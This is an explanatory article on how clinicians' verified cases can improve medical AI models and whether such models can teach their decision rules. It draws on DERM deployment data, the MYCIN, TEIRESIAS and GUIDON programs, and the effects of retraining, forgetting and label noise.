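# Mutual Learning Between Clinicians and AI Systems: Feedback That Improves the AI, and Whether AI Can Teach Its Decision Rules

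## The two directions of learning and the terms needed

In mutual learning, clinicians and AI systems each get better at a medical task through contact with the other. Clinicians supply cases whose true diagnosis they have established, and developers use those cases to improve the system. Clinicians, in turn, may be able to learn a pattern that a system has found in many thousands of patient records, then use it on their own. Developers have a standard method for training a model on cases. Extracting a pattern from a model and teaching it to clinicians is much less settled, and may not always be possible.

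### One lesion, two opinions and a biopsy

As a basic example, two hospitals in England used DERM in their skin-cancer service from July 2021 to October 2022. DERM is a Skin Analytics program that assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), some of them Skin Analytics staff, describe the service in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. When DERM classed all of a patient's lesions as benign, the patient became eligible for discharge, but a consultant dermatologist reviewed the case within 48 hours and could overrule the program. At the Birmingham hospital, the first version of DERM marked 1,393 patients for discharge, and the dermatologist overruled it on 502 of them. Eleven skin cancers were found among those 502 patients.

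In one of the eleven cases, DERM's output was "benign", the dermatologist disagreed, and a laboratory examination of the tissue showed cancer. The developer now has a photograph, the correct diagnosis, and proof that DERM got it wrong. If the developer adds the case to the next version's training data, that version may give similar lesions a higher risk score.

Now suppose the biopsy had come back benign. The dermatologist would learn from the biopsy, not the program, that she had misjudged this lesion. To learn from the program, she would need to know what in the photograph had led to its output, whether the same feature marks other harmless lesions, and whether she can see it herself. She would also need a series of cases in which the program was right and she was wrong, because one correct call could be luck. *How and What Can Humans Learn from Being in the Loop?* (2020) proposes sorting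 cases for this purpose in a "contradiction matrix", a grid of where human and machine predictions agree or conflict, and describes a small trial of the idea with lung specialists reading X-rays.

### How a model learns from labelled cases

An image model is a long calculation that takes in numbers for the brightness and colour of each point in a photograph and produces a score for each possible diagnosis. The calculation uses parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, which start at more or less arbitrary values. During training, software runs the calculation on a case with a label (the answer attached to it) and measures how far the score fell from that label. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over the whole collection of cases many times.

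A model's decision rule is the mapping from a patient's data to an output that its final parameters compute. Nobody writes this rule by hand, as they might write "an irregular border suggests melanoma", and it exists whether or not anyone can state it. People choose the thresholds that determine which output a score produces. DERM outputs the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses, so a lesion that is more likely a harmless growth still gets the output "melanoma" if its melanoma score is high enough. A dermatologist who took that output as the most likely diagnosis would misread it.

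Training fits a model's parameters to the labels, and a wrong label affects them as much as a correct one, so the source of each label matters. A clinician's opinion is her judgement of the case. It becomes a correction when she records it against the model's output, where a developer could adopt it as the new label. A verified case is one whose true answer someone has established independently of the AI, for example by biopsy or by following the patient for long enough.

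The Birmingham figures show how much these can differ. The dermatologist's 502 reversals were corrections, but a hospital dermatologist then reviewed the same patients, in some cases with better photographs, and discharged 197 of them after all. A developer who had relabelled all 502 cases as suspicious would probably have trained the next version to flag many harmless lesions. The reversals may still have been the right decisions for the patients, even where they would make poor training labels, because sending a doubtful case for a second look does little harm compared with missing a cancer.

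Verification can itself be unreliable. In the DERM study, every cancer had laboratory confirmation, but a dermatologist's assessment was enough to classify a lesion as benign, so some of the cases counted as benign rest on opinion. This is normal in the field. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven prospective studies. All of them used tissue examination for lesions suspected of melanoma, but some relied on follow-up or expert agreement for benign ones. Nine did not report whether the pathologist already knew the dermatologist's diagnosis, so the pathologist's answer may not have been independent. Doctors also seldom biopsy lesions that look harmless, which can cause verification bias, the error that arises when the cases checked differ systematically from those left unchecked.

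### Sensitivity and specificity

Whether a model has improved depends on which errors one counts. In a hypothetical set of 100 lesions, 10 are melanomas and 90 are benign. A model correctly flags 9 of the melanomas and wrongly flags 18 of the benign lesions. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it flags, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, is 72 out of 90, or 80%. It is right on 81 of the 100 lesions. A model that called every lesion benign would be right on 90, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the disease is rare.

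Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more disease and disturbs more healthy people, so the two figures usually pull against each other. Skin Analytics replaced the first version of DERM with a second in April 2022, and the Birmingham results that Thomas and colleagues give for the two versions look like this:

| Task and measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, sensitivity | 133 of 140 (95.0%) | 58 of 58 (100%) |
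| Melanoma, specificity | 2,643 of 4,495 (58.8%) | 2,045 of 2,527 (80.9%) |
| Any lesion needing referral, sensitivity | 1,667 of 1,784 (93.4%) | 673 of 770 (87.4%) |
| Any lesion needing referral, specificity | 1,408 of 2,851 (49.4%) | 1,333 of 1,815 (73.4%) |

On melanoma, the second version looks better on both measures, although detecting all 58 cases is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity of about 94%. On the wider task, which includes precancerous lesions, it spared many more people a referral but missed a larger share of those who needed one. The figures exclude lesions without a final diagnosis. The study team's published *Response* to a commentary accepts that these losses caused some bias, but argues that it was not enough to undermine the results.

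Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity for melanoma of 80.9% for AI and 78.6% for dermatologists, with specificities of 75.6% and 75.3%. AI and dermatologists could have averages this close and still make quite different mistakes, and each can learn from the other only where their mistakes differ.

### Retraining, and why most medical models stay fixed

Retraining means updating a model with new labelled cases after its developers first built it. They add the new cases to the old collection and run the training again, starting from the existing parameters or from scratch. Any parameter may change, so the new version can get cases wrong that the old one got right. Developers therefore test every version on a separate set of cases that they keep out of training.

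Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested successive versions of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the same 4,067 patients. As the training data doubled from 8,134 to 16,268 records from one hospital, sensitivity rose from 72.3% to 75.3% and specificity stayed near 93%. Later they deliberately added 25,000 records with corrupted labels and measurements. Sensitivity fell to 42.8% and specificity rose to 99.9%, because the model raised far fewer alarms. They designed this sequence to test a set of safety checks, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in hospitals. It does show that adding similar cases may improve a model only slightly, and that adding corrupted ones can make it miss many more patients with sepsis.

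That asymmetry is one reason medical models on the market generally stay locked between updates, as Afdideh and colleagues put it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026. A model that changed with every correction would soon differ from the one its regulator had assessed. China's regulator forbids devices to learn while in use and requires identical inputs to produce identical results, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If new training data make a statistically significant difference to performance, the manufacturer must submit the new version for review.

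The FDA offers a more flexible route, the predetermined change control plan, in which a company agrees in advance what it may change and how it will test the result. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that this is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. The company IMVARIA used such a plan for Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, nearly all of whom had a tissue diagnosis. Sensitivity went from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The developers had trained the new component on the same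 group of patients as the old version, adding age, sex and a breathing measurement, which shows that an updated model has not necessarily learned from anyone's corrections.

The same caution applies to DERM. Dermatologists in Birmingham overruled the second version on 588 patients and found no cancers among them, whereas they had found eleven among the patients on whom they overruled the first version. But the two versions were used on different patients, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the earlier misses contributed to the difference.

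This makes learning uneven in daily use. Greengrass (2026) observes in *Transforming clinical reasoning* that clinicians keep revising what they know with each new experience, whereas clinical AI tools usually apply what they learned beforehand without modifying it. If a dermatologist overrules a locked model, it will still give the same output for the same photograph the next day.

### Definitions of mutual learning

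Wang and Chen (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Mutual Learning*, define mutual learning as the process in which people and AI agents "preserve, exchange, and improve knowledge" while they work together. They divide it into four steps:

1. Researchers draw out what human experts know, through interviews, observation and analysis of the task.
2. Developers build that knowledge into the structure of the model, or into constraints on its training.
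3. Explanation methods extract what the model has found, either for a single output or for its behaviour overall.
4. Designers put the extracted knowledge into a form that people can take in and use.

Their medical example covers the first half of this sequence. A group modelled an anaesthesiologist's knowledge of low blood pressure during surgery, shaped a neural network to match it, and then trained the network on real operations. Wang and Chen offer less on the second half. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and they concede that it remains unclear how to use knowledge extracted from AI, which often does not fit the way human knowledge is organized. They also acknowledge that experts are sometimes wrong, and in their scheme an expert's mistaken belief could pass straight into the model. Verified cases are one protection against that.

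Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues (2023), in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, start from a shared task instead of a store of expertise. People and a model classify the same material, exchange feedback, adjust their own definitions of the categories, and repeat the cycle. The idea came partly from people studying in pairs, as in the Jewish tradition of Havruta, which Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav (2023) take as a model in *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*. The group built a system called Fusion to sort messages in online forums about drug trafficking and hacking, and ran two experiments over eight cycles of learning. In an earlier report on Fusion, *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues (2021) found that experts clearly improved the model's classification over time, but described capturing what people and machine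 had learned jointly as an open challenge.

The cycle partly fits medicine. *What it takes to control AI by design* (2026), which develops the same method, separates a stable mode, for use under oversight, from an adaptive mode, for learning. This resembles the alternation of locked versions and updates in medicine. The fit is weaker for expert corrections. No test like a biopsy can check the category of a forum message, which is largely what a competent expert takes it to be, so an expert's correction is close to the truth. In the skin clinic, however, most of the corrections led to no cancer being found.

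*Reciprocal learning in human–machine collaboration* (Nixdorf, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review across many disciplines, sets a stricter test for reciprocal learning. Both sides must learn something that improves their performance of the task, and learning only how to communicate with the other side does not count. The review began with 118,543 search records and ended with 72 relevant publications, about half of them conceptual. Many of the excluded records treated people only as a source of data or as users of the finished model.

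### Trust, understanding and ability

Suppose DERM flags a lesion that the dermatologist had thought harmless. She may trust the output and order a biopsy because the program has a good record. She may also understand the output, if she knows which feature of the lesion raised the score and why that feature indicates cancer. Or she may be able to apply the rule herself and identify the next such lesion without the program. Only this last ability is knowledge transfer, and only if it lasts and came from something the AI had found.

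Studies can easily measure one of these and appear to have measured another. Wang and Chen cite earlier work by Wang on a program that supported graduate admissions. Users rated a display of the most influential variables as the most helpful information, because it let them compare the program's pattern of judgement with their own and decide whether to trust it. This is useful evidence about trust, but it doesn't show whether anyone became a better judge of applicants. Similarly, a dermatologist who learns which lesions DERM tends to get wrong will work better with DERM without improving at unaided diagnosis.

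When a rule is short, understanding it is nearly enough to be able to apply it. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for brain injury in children that clinicians developed with an AI agent. The rule consists of five weighted yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child lost consciousness, and a doctor who has read it can apply it with pencil and paper. With an image model, a doctor can understand an explanation and still be unable to apply it. A saliency map, which colours the parts of an image said to have influenced the output, may direct the dermatologist to one edge of a lesion without showing what about that edge mattered. Even a correct explanation is of little use to her if it depends on differences too fine for the eye.

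Doctors can also gain an ability without understanding it. Experts recognize many conditions at a glance through tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words, and a doctor who sees enough examples might learn a machine's pattern the same way. Asking doctors for their reasons would miss this kind of learning. The direct test is to give them new cases without the AI and compare their performance with that of similar doctors who never saw what the AI had found.

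*Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction* (Cha, 2025) shows that doctors and a model can both improve without the doctors learning any pattern the model discovered. In the experiment, 127 doctors, none of them radiologists, read chest X-rays over four rounds. In each round they judged test images unaided, studied seven more images for twelve seconds each, and then labelled another thirty, which were used to retrain a small model. Doctors were randomly assigned to see the seven images with their true labels or, as a control, without them. By the last round, the doctors who had seen labels were clearly more accurate, as were the models trained on their answers. The doctors' gain showed up in unaided tests, but it came from outcome feedback, since they had studied correct answers.

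## Case histories: medical programs built from doctors' rules

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It used about 450 rules that doctors had helped write and that anyone could print out and read. The doctors in Cha's experiment, by contrast, never saw how the model reached its answers, and showing them an image model's workings would have meant giving them a very long list of numbers. The Stanford group then tried both directions of mutual learning, building one program to help doctors correct MYCIN's rules and another to teach the rules to medical students.

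### How MYCIN chained its rules

One of the rules concerns alcoholism. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his paper "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", gives its content, which comes to this:

> If the infection is meningitis, and there is only circumstantial evidence of its cause, and the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic, then the organism may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2).

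MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer, such as which organisms the treatment should cover. It looked up every rule with a conclusion about that question, then treated each condition in those rules as a new question, which other rules might answer. When a chain of rules ended in a plain fact about the patient, it asked the doctor. For the alcoholism rule, it asked about drinking only after establishing that the patient had meningitis and then that the meningitis was bacterial.

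The numbers in brackets are certainty factors, which run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). MYCIN translated .3 as "weakly suggestive" evidence and .8 as "strongly suggestive". When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second closed part of the remaining gap to certainty, so factors of .3 and .4 combined to .3 + .4 × (1 − .3) = .58. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team first tried to treat the numbers as probabilities but gave up a purely probabilistic reading. Clancey found that in rules about causes, the factors generally mixed the strength of the evidence with a judgement of how important that diagnosis was to consider when choosing treatment, so a student who took .3 to mean a 30% chance would have misread the rule. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later described the scheme's limits and argued for belief networks, which follow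 probability theory.

A doctor could type WHY in reply to any question MYCIN asked. In one consultation it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences). The first WHY displayed a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. The second displayed a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids, and the third a rule linking steroids to meningitis from *E. coli* and similar bacteria. By then the doctor knew exactly how the program would use her answer, but not why steroids point to *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response and let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

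### The blinded evaluation

The rules were worth teaching only if they produced good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. Together with MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatments the patients had actually received, this made ten sets of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

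| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The ten prescribers differed by more than chance would explain, partly because of the student's low score, but this doesn't show that the program was better than the best doctors. The last column comes closest to a test against verified cases, because it depends on the organism the hospital eventually identified. In that column, MYCIN tied with three of the specialists and with the treatment actually given.

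The rest of the comparison relied on expert opinion, and the experts often disagreed. In one case MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, but the other four evaluators would have added a second drug and rated the program's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation. They also left open whether practising doctors would accept the program and how it would affect patients. Three years earlier, Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described MYCIN as operating only in a research setting.

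### Correcting the rules with TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS so that a doctor who could not program could find a fault in the rules and repair it. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, prints a whole session. MYCIN had concluded that a patient with a bloodstream infection probably had *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*, and the expert disagreed. The repair went as follows:

1. The expert marked *Pseudomonas* as wrong and named two organisms that should have appeared, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.
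2. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. One of its conditions was that the organism's category was unknown. The expert accepted the rule, but replied that MYCIN should have known the category: the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have established this category, and marked the condition that had failed in each. One of them, for instance, applied only to infections caught in hospital. The expert judged that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule had to be missing.
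4. The expert typed a new rule in English. If a patient has a primary bloodstream infection and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. The program misread each line as two conditions, and the expert corrected its version.
5. TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with existing rules on the same topic. Similar rules usually also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, so the program proposed adding "the gut", which was the answer on file for this patient. The expert agreed.
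6. TEIRESIAS ran the case again. *Pseudomonas* had gone, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* had appeared.

One rule removed three errors by letting MYCIN establish the category. MYCIN then stopped applying the *Pseudomonas* rule and applied another rule that gave the two missing organisms.

This is much more precise than retraining, in which a new case may shift any of a model's parameters. The expert could see which step had failed and change only that step. Davis also argues that a specific mistake helps experts say what they know. They can more easily explain what they know about this patient that would have prevented the error than answer a general question such as "What should I know about the patient?" Their explanation may be a rule that nobody has put into words before.

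The session was a staged demonstration, however. Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and the program's log lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of the replacement. The demonstration shows that the method can repair a fault when a single missing rule is known to be the cause, but it does not show whether practising doctors could trace real faults this way. TEIRESIAS also let the expert make the final decision, so a mistaken expert could have added a mistaken rule, and it checked the repair only on the case that had prompted it. Davis acknowledges that he had only briefly considered a new rule's effect on the rest of the collection. The condition about the gut came from one patient, and he concedes that the right condition may be broader.

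TEIRESIAS required a short reason for every change, because the experts on the project had sometimes been astonished by an old rule and wondered why anyone had added it. The reason recorded for the new rule is that the system had failed to work out the category, which had let another rule go wrong. That explains the repair to a programmer, but the log doesn't include what a medical student would want to know, which is why this kind of infection suggests gut bacteria.

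### GUIDON and the student who was right

William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, had a tutoring program called GUIDON running by early 1979. According to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, the team at first believed that MYCIN's rules and tables would be enough to teach from and that only teaching skill was missing. Clancey supplied that skill in about 200 additional rules for conducting a lesson. In the sessions described in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979), the student acted as a consultant, asking for facts about a patient and proposing diagnoses, while GUIDON compared each step with what MYCIN had done on the same case. The paper defines success as the student looking for the relevant facts and drawing appropriate conclusions in new and difficult cases. This is close to a test of knowledge transfer, but Clancey's 1986 review of the project reports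 no results from such a test.

That review, *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986), instead describes a dialogue that changed Clancey's mind about the rules. A student suggested that the organism might be *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that organism, yet one of MYCIN's rules links *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion from the rule, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave.

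The tutor could not identify which condition in a rule was the medical evidence. The alcoholism rule requires the patient to be over 17 only so that the program won't ask whether a child drinks. Its first three conditions determine when to consider the rule, and only the last one points to an organism. In the *Neisseria* rule, however, the patient's age is the evidence. MYCIN's notation treated all these conditions alike, which did not harm its prescriptions.

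The order of MYCIN's questions was also a poor model for students. In one consultation it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, infection in hospital, two kinds of throat and ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. A doctor would usually group such questions around the diagnosis she had in mind. At this level MYCIN tried its rules in the order in which people had entered them, so a student who copied the sequence would have learned an arbitrary order.

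### The rule against tetracycline

Clancey's best-known example is a rule of one line: if the patient is under 8 (under 7 in his later accounts), don't prescribe tetracycline. He had puzzled over it since his first months on the project. In Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls knowing what all the words meant and still not understanding why the rule was correct. His 1983 paper fills in the missing steps:

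tetracycline given to a young child → the drug binds to growing bones and teeth → the teeth discolour → this is an undesirable change to the body → don't give the drug

Someone who knows only the rule against giving tetracycline to young children will follow it even when a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug is available. Knowing that the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth lets them see that treating the infection matters more, and that they should break the rule.

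Clancey calls this kind of reason support, and distinguishes it from two other things the rule omits, structure and strategy. Structure is how a doctor classifies the rule, for example by grouping a child's age with pregnancy among the facts about a patient that can exclude a drug. Strategy is the plan that leads the doctor to consider the rule at the right moment. A doctor who sees a four-year-old works out what is wrong, considers treatments, and then checks for reasons against each one, which is when she rules out tetracycline.

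Clancey argues that students need reasons for rules partly to remember them, even if experts can manage without the reasons. When his team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, very often they couldn't, or they answered slowly and tentatively. A reason can help a student remember a rule even if it is false. Students had long learned that bacterial meningitis lowers the glucose in spinal fluid because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid. However, a false reason could easily mislead students about when to break the rule.

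The claim that a rule can be fully visible and still teach little is stronger in some cases than in others. It is an overstatement for the tetracycline rule alone, since anyone who has read that rule can follow it and will usually be right. The claim is stronger for a rule about protein in spinal fluid, which divides the measurement into five ranges and gives several certainty factors for each. Few people could memorize the table or see its point. The expert reduced it to two statements: a value below 40 suggests a viral infection, and one above 100 suggests a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous one. The claim is strongest for the collection as a whole, because hundreds of separate rules give a student no plan for using them.

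The evidence comes from one program, and mostly from the man who was trying to teach with it. It is enough to prove that the problem exists and explain how it arises, because the *Neisseria* dialogue can be traced to conditions in particular rules. It doesn't show how often readable rules fail learners. Measuring that would have required giving one group of students the rules alone and another group the rules with reasons, then testing both on new cases.

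### What NEOMYCIN changed

By the end of 1980 Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger had designed a replacement, NEOMYCIN. They recorded the classes of Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher, and noticed that much of his advice mentioned no disease. He told students to ask general questions early, and to consider what else could be wrong before going into the details of infection.

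NEOMYCIN therefore separated medical facts from the method of diagnosis. The facts included a classification of diseases, with conditions that doctors might confuse with meningitis. The method consisted of 75 general rules in 29 groups. Under one rule, the program investigates any unusual causes of a suspected disease. For bacterial meningitis, this means considering organisms that infect people with weakened defences. MYCIN had started at "infection" and worked down through every branch. NEOMYCIN could start from a diagnosis suggested by the first symptoms, move up to broader alternatives, and then move down to specific causes. When a user asked the reason for a question, the program could cite the diagnosis it was testing.

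These changes dealt with strategy and structure. Clancey largely left support aside, calling it a "bottomless pit", because each causal step raises a question about the one beneath it. He reported some signs that the method could be taught, though they came from people who had learned from Beckett rather than from a program. Beckett's best student reasoned as Beckett had described in class, and Clancey found he could ask sensible questions about cases even when he lacked the medical knowledge to solve them.

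### Rules from doctors and rules from data

The knowledge missing from MYCIN could be recovered because people had written its rules. Rebuilding the rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the original authors, who could be asked what each condition was for. A model trained on data has no such author. Its developers can say how they trained it, but there may be no one who knows why a pattern predicts a disease, or the pattern may be an accident of one hospital's records. Even when a person can read a modern interpretable model's whole rule, the reasons behind it may be missing.

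MYCIN's rules came from specialists' experience, with additions from published cases and hospital records, so GUIDON could at best have taught what some doctors already knew. Davis points out that programs that derive rules from examples can in theory find things their developers did not know, whereas TEIRESIAS depended on an expert who could state the rule precisely. He also thought his method was poorly suited to tasks such as recognizing images, which much of medical AI now does.

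Looking back, Clancey rejected the idea that expertise is a stock of items to transfer from experts to a program and then to students. He would have started by giving MYCIN to medical students with examples of what it could do, then challenged them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why. With verified cases, the same exercise could be tried on a model whose reasoning nobody can read, and each failure the students found would also give its developers a case to use.

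## Theory: how verified cases improve a model

TEIRESIAS let an expert add a missing rule to MYCIN, but an expert cannot do this with a model trained on data. A verified case can change such a model only through training, and the case's effect depends heavily on the other cases in the collection.

### What one corrected case changes

Take a toy model that scores skin lesions on three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). It multiplies each feature by a parameter, adds the results to a fourth parameter that applies to every lesion, and converts the total into a probability of cancer. For a lesion with all three features the total is −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. Then a biopsy shows cancer. Training on this case takes three steps:

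1. The model makes its prediction, 10%.
2. A formula called the loss turns the distance between prediction and label into one number. A common choice, cross-entropy, takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Here that is −ln(0.10), or 2.3. Had the model predicted 90%, the loss would have been only 0.1.
3. To reduce the loss, each parameter in this model moves by the error (1 − 0.10 = 0.90) times a small step size. With a step of 0.1, all four parameters rise by 0.09, the total rises by 0.36, and the prediction for this lesion goes from 10% to 13.7%.

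The model would probably still miss the lesion. It would also give a slightly higher score to every harmless lesion that shares a feature with it. Real steps are usually much smaller. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained each model on 40,000 past tests to predict laboratory results, with a step size of 0.0001.

Repeating the step many times doesn't give one case much more influence, because training on the other cases counteracts it. If a model cannot tell a group of lesions apart, it minimizes cross-entropy by predicting the share of them labeled cancer. Suppose the training data contain 200 lesions of similar appearance, 10 of them cancers, so the model predicts 5%. Adding one missed cancer of that appearance raises the prediction to 11 out of 201, or 5.5%. Adding 40 raises it to 50 out of 240, or 21%, which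 may be enough to cross the threshold for an alarm. If the 40 missed cancers all looked different from one another, the prediction for each group would barely change.

The same arithmetic can give developers the wrong answer if they collect only the failures. If the clinic that supplied those 40 cancers also saw 700 harmless lesions of the same appearance, the true share of cancers is 50 out of 940, about 5%, and the original prediction was right. A model retrained on the cancers alone would raise many false alarms.

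### Forgetting

Ordinary training mixes old and new cases, so the old ones limit how much the new ones change the model. If developers continue training on new cases alone, the model can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, measured forgetting by training a language model on ten biomedical text tasks one after another, in eight different orders. After the last task, the model's average accuracy across all ten was between 19% and 36%, depending on the order. Training on all ten together gave about 76%. Replay, which mixes some stored old cases into each round of new ones, gave 58% to 64%. Penalizing changes to parameters that mattered to earlier tasks gave 41% to 56%. Giving each task its own small set of parameters worked best, keeping accuracy above 72% in most orders.

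Ten different tasks, from answering questions to sorting papers by topic, are a harsher test of forgetting than a second hospital's photographs of the same disease, but models also forget within one task. Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025) found this in *Stable-Drift* when they trained a model to recognize COVID-19 on CT scans from one hospital after another. They reduced the forgetting by replaying scans from the patients whose internal representation in the model had shifted most. Developers can also limit which parameters may change. In *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in gynaecological images, restricting changes to the middle of the network preserved old abilities but allowed little new learning. Wider changes allowed more new learning but also caused more forgetting.

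An update can raise a model's average accuracy while introducing new errors. Suppose a new version corrects 60 of 1,000 test cases and gets 40 wrong that the old one had right. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but a clinician who had learned where the old version was reliable now faces 40 unfamiliar errors. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) calls such cases negative flips and measures their share of all cases. Rechecking only the cases on which the old model was unsure would miss some of them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared six pairs of old and new language models and found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers became wrong.

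### Choosing which cases to verify

Biopsies and experts' time are expensive, so developers want to use them on the cases that will improve the model most. In active learning, software selects unlabelled cases and requests their true labels. The simplest method selects cases with predictions near 50%. In the toy model, a case with a prediction of 50% produces an error of 0.5 whatever the biopsy shows, whereas a case with a prediction of 2% usually produces an error of 0.02 and barely changes the model.

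A more careful method estimates how much labelling each candidate would improve the model. The software calculates the improvement if the answer were "cancer" and if it were "benign", then weights the two results by the model's current probabilities. This takes far more computing, but it deals with a weakness of the simple method. A prediction of 50% may mean that the model has seen too few lesions of this kind. It may also mean that half of them really are cancers and nothing in the photograph distinguishes them, in which case another label won't help. Another way to tell these situations apart, which takes less computing, is to train several versions of the model and pick cases on which they disagree. *Unifying Active Learning and Semi-Supervised Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes other methods, which pick cases unlike any already labelled to avoid near-duplicates.

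The gains in practice are less certain than the theory suggests. *nnActive* (2025) tested several uncertainty-based methods for choosing which parts of 3D medical scans an expert should outline. All of them beat purely random choice, but none reliably beat a random choice that favoured regions containing the structures of interest. A later method, from *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026), was the most consistent at outperforming both random and uncertainty-based selection on the same four datasets. Cha presents his or her experiment as a form of active learning, but it drew the 30 cases for each round of labelling at random.

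Many developers will train models on the cases that clinicians dispute, which arrive at no extra cost. Active learning that selects uncertain cases would miss some of these. For example, if a model gives a melanoma only a 2% probability of being melanoma, active learning would skip it, but a dermatologist may object immediately. Disputed cases leave out mistakes that the model and the clinician both make, as well as doubtful cases on which they agree, where a biopsy might have been informative. Developers also can't estimate the model's overall error rate from disputed or uncertain cases, because neither group is representative of all cases.

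### How many extra cases random errors cost

Clinicians' corrections are sometimes wrong, and random mistakes have a calculable cost. Suppose each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the case, and a decision rule has a true error rate of r. The rule disagrees with a label either because the label is right and the rule is wrong, with probability (1 − e)r, or because the label is wrong and the rule is right, with probability e(1 − r). Added together, these give:

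observed disagreement = e + r(1 − 2e)

Take two rules with true error rates of 10% and 20%. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the rules disagree with the labels on 26% and 32% of cases. The better rule is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 6. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out this result, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published in 1988, and derives how many cases are enough:

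m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

Here m is the number of cases, H the number of candidate rules, ε the error rate that the chosen rule must stay below, and δ the accepted risk of failure. The square appears because chance variation in a proportion falls only with the square root of the number of cases. Detecting a lead 0.6 times as large therefore requires 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many cases.

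| Share of labels wrong (e) | Lead that remains (1 − 2e) | Cases needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

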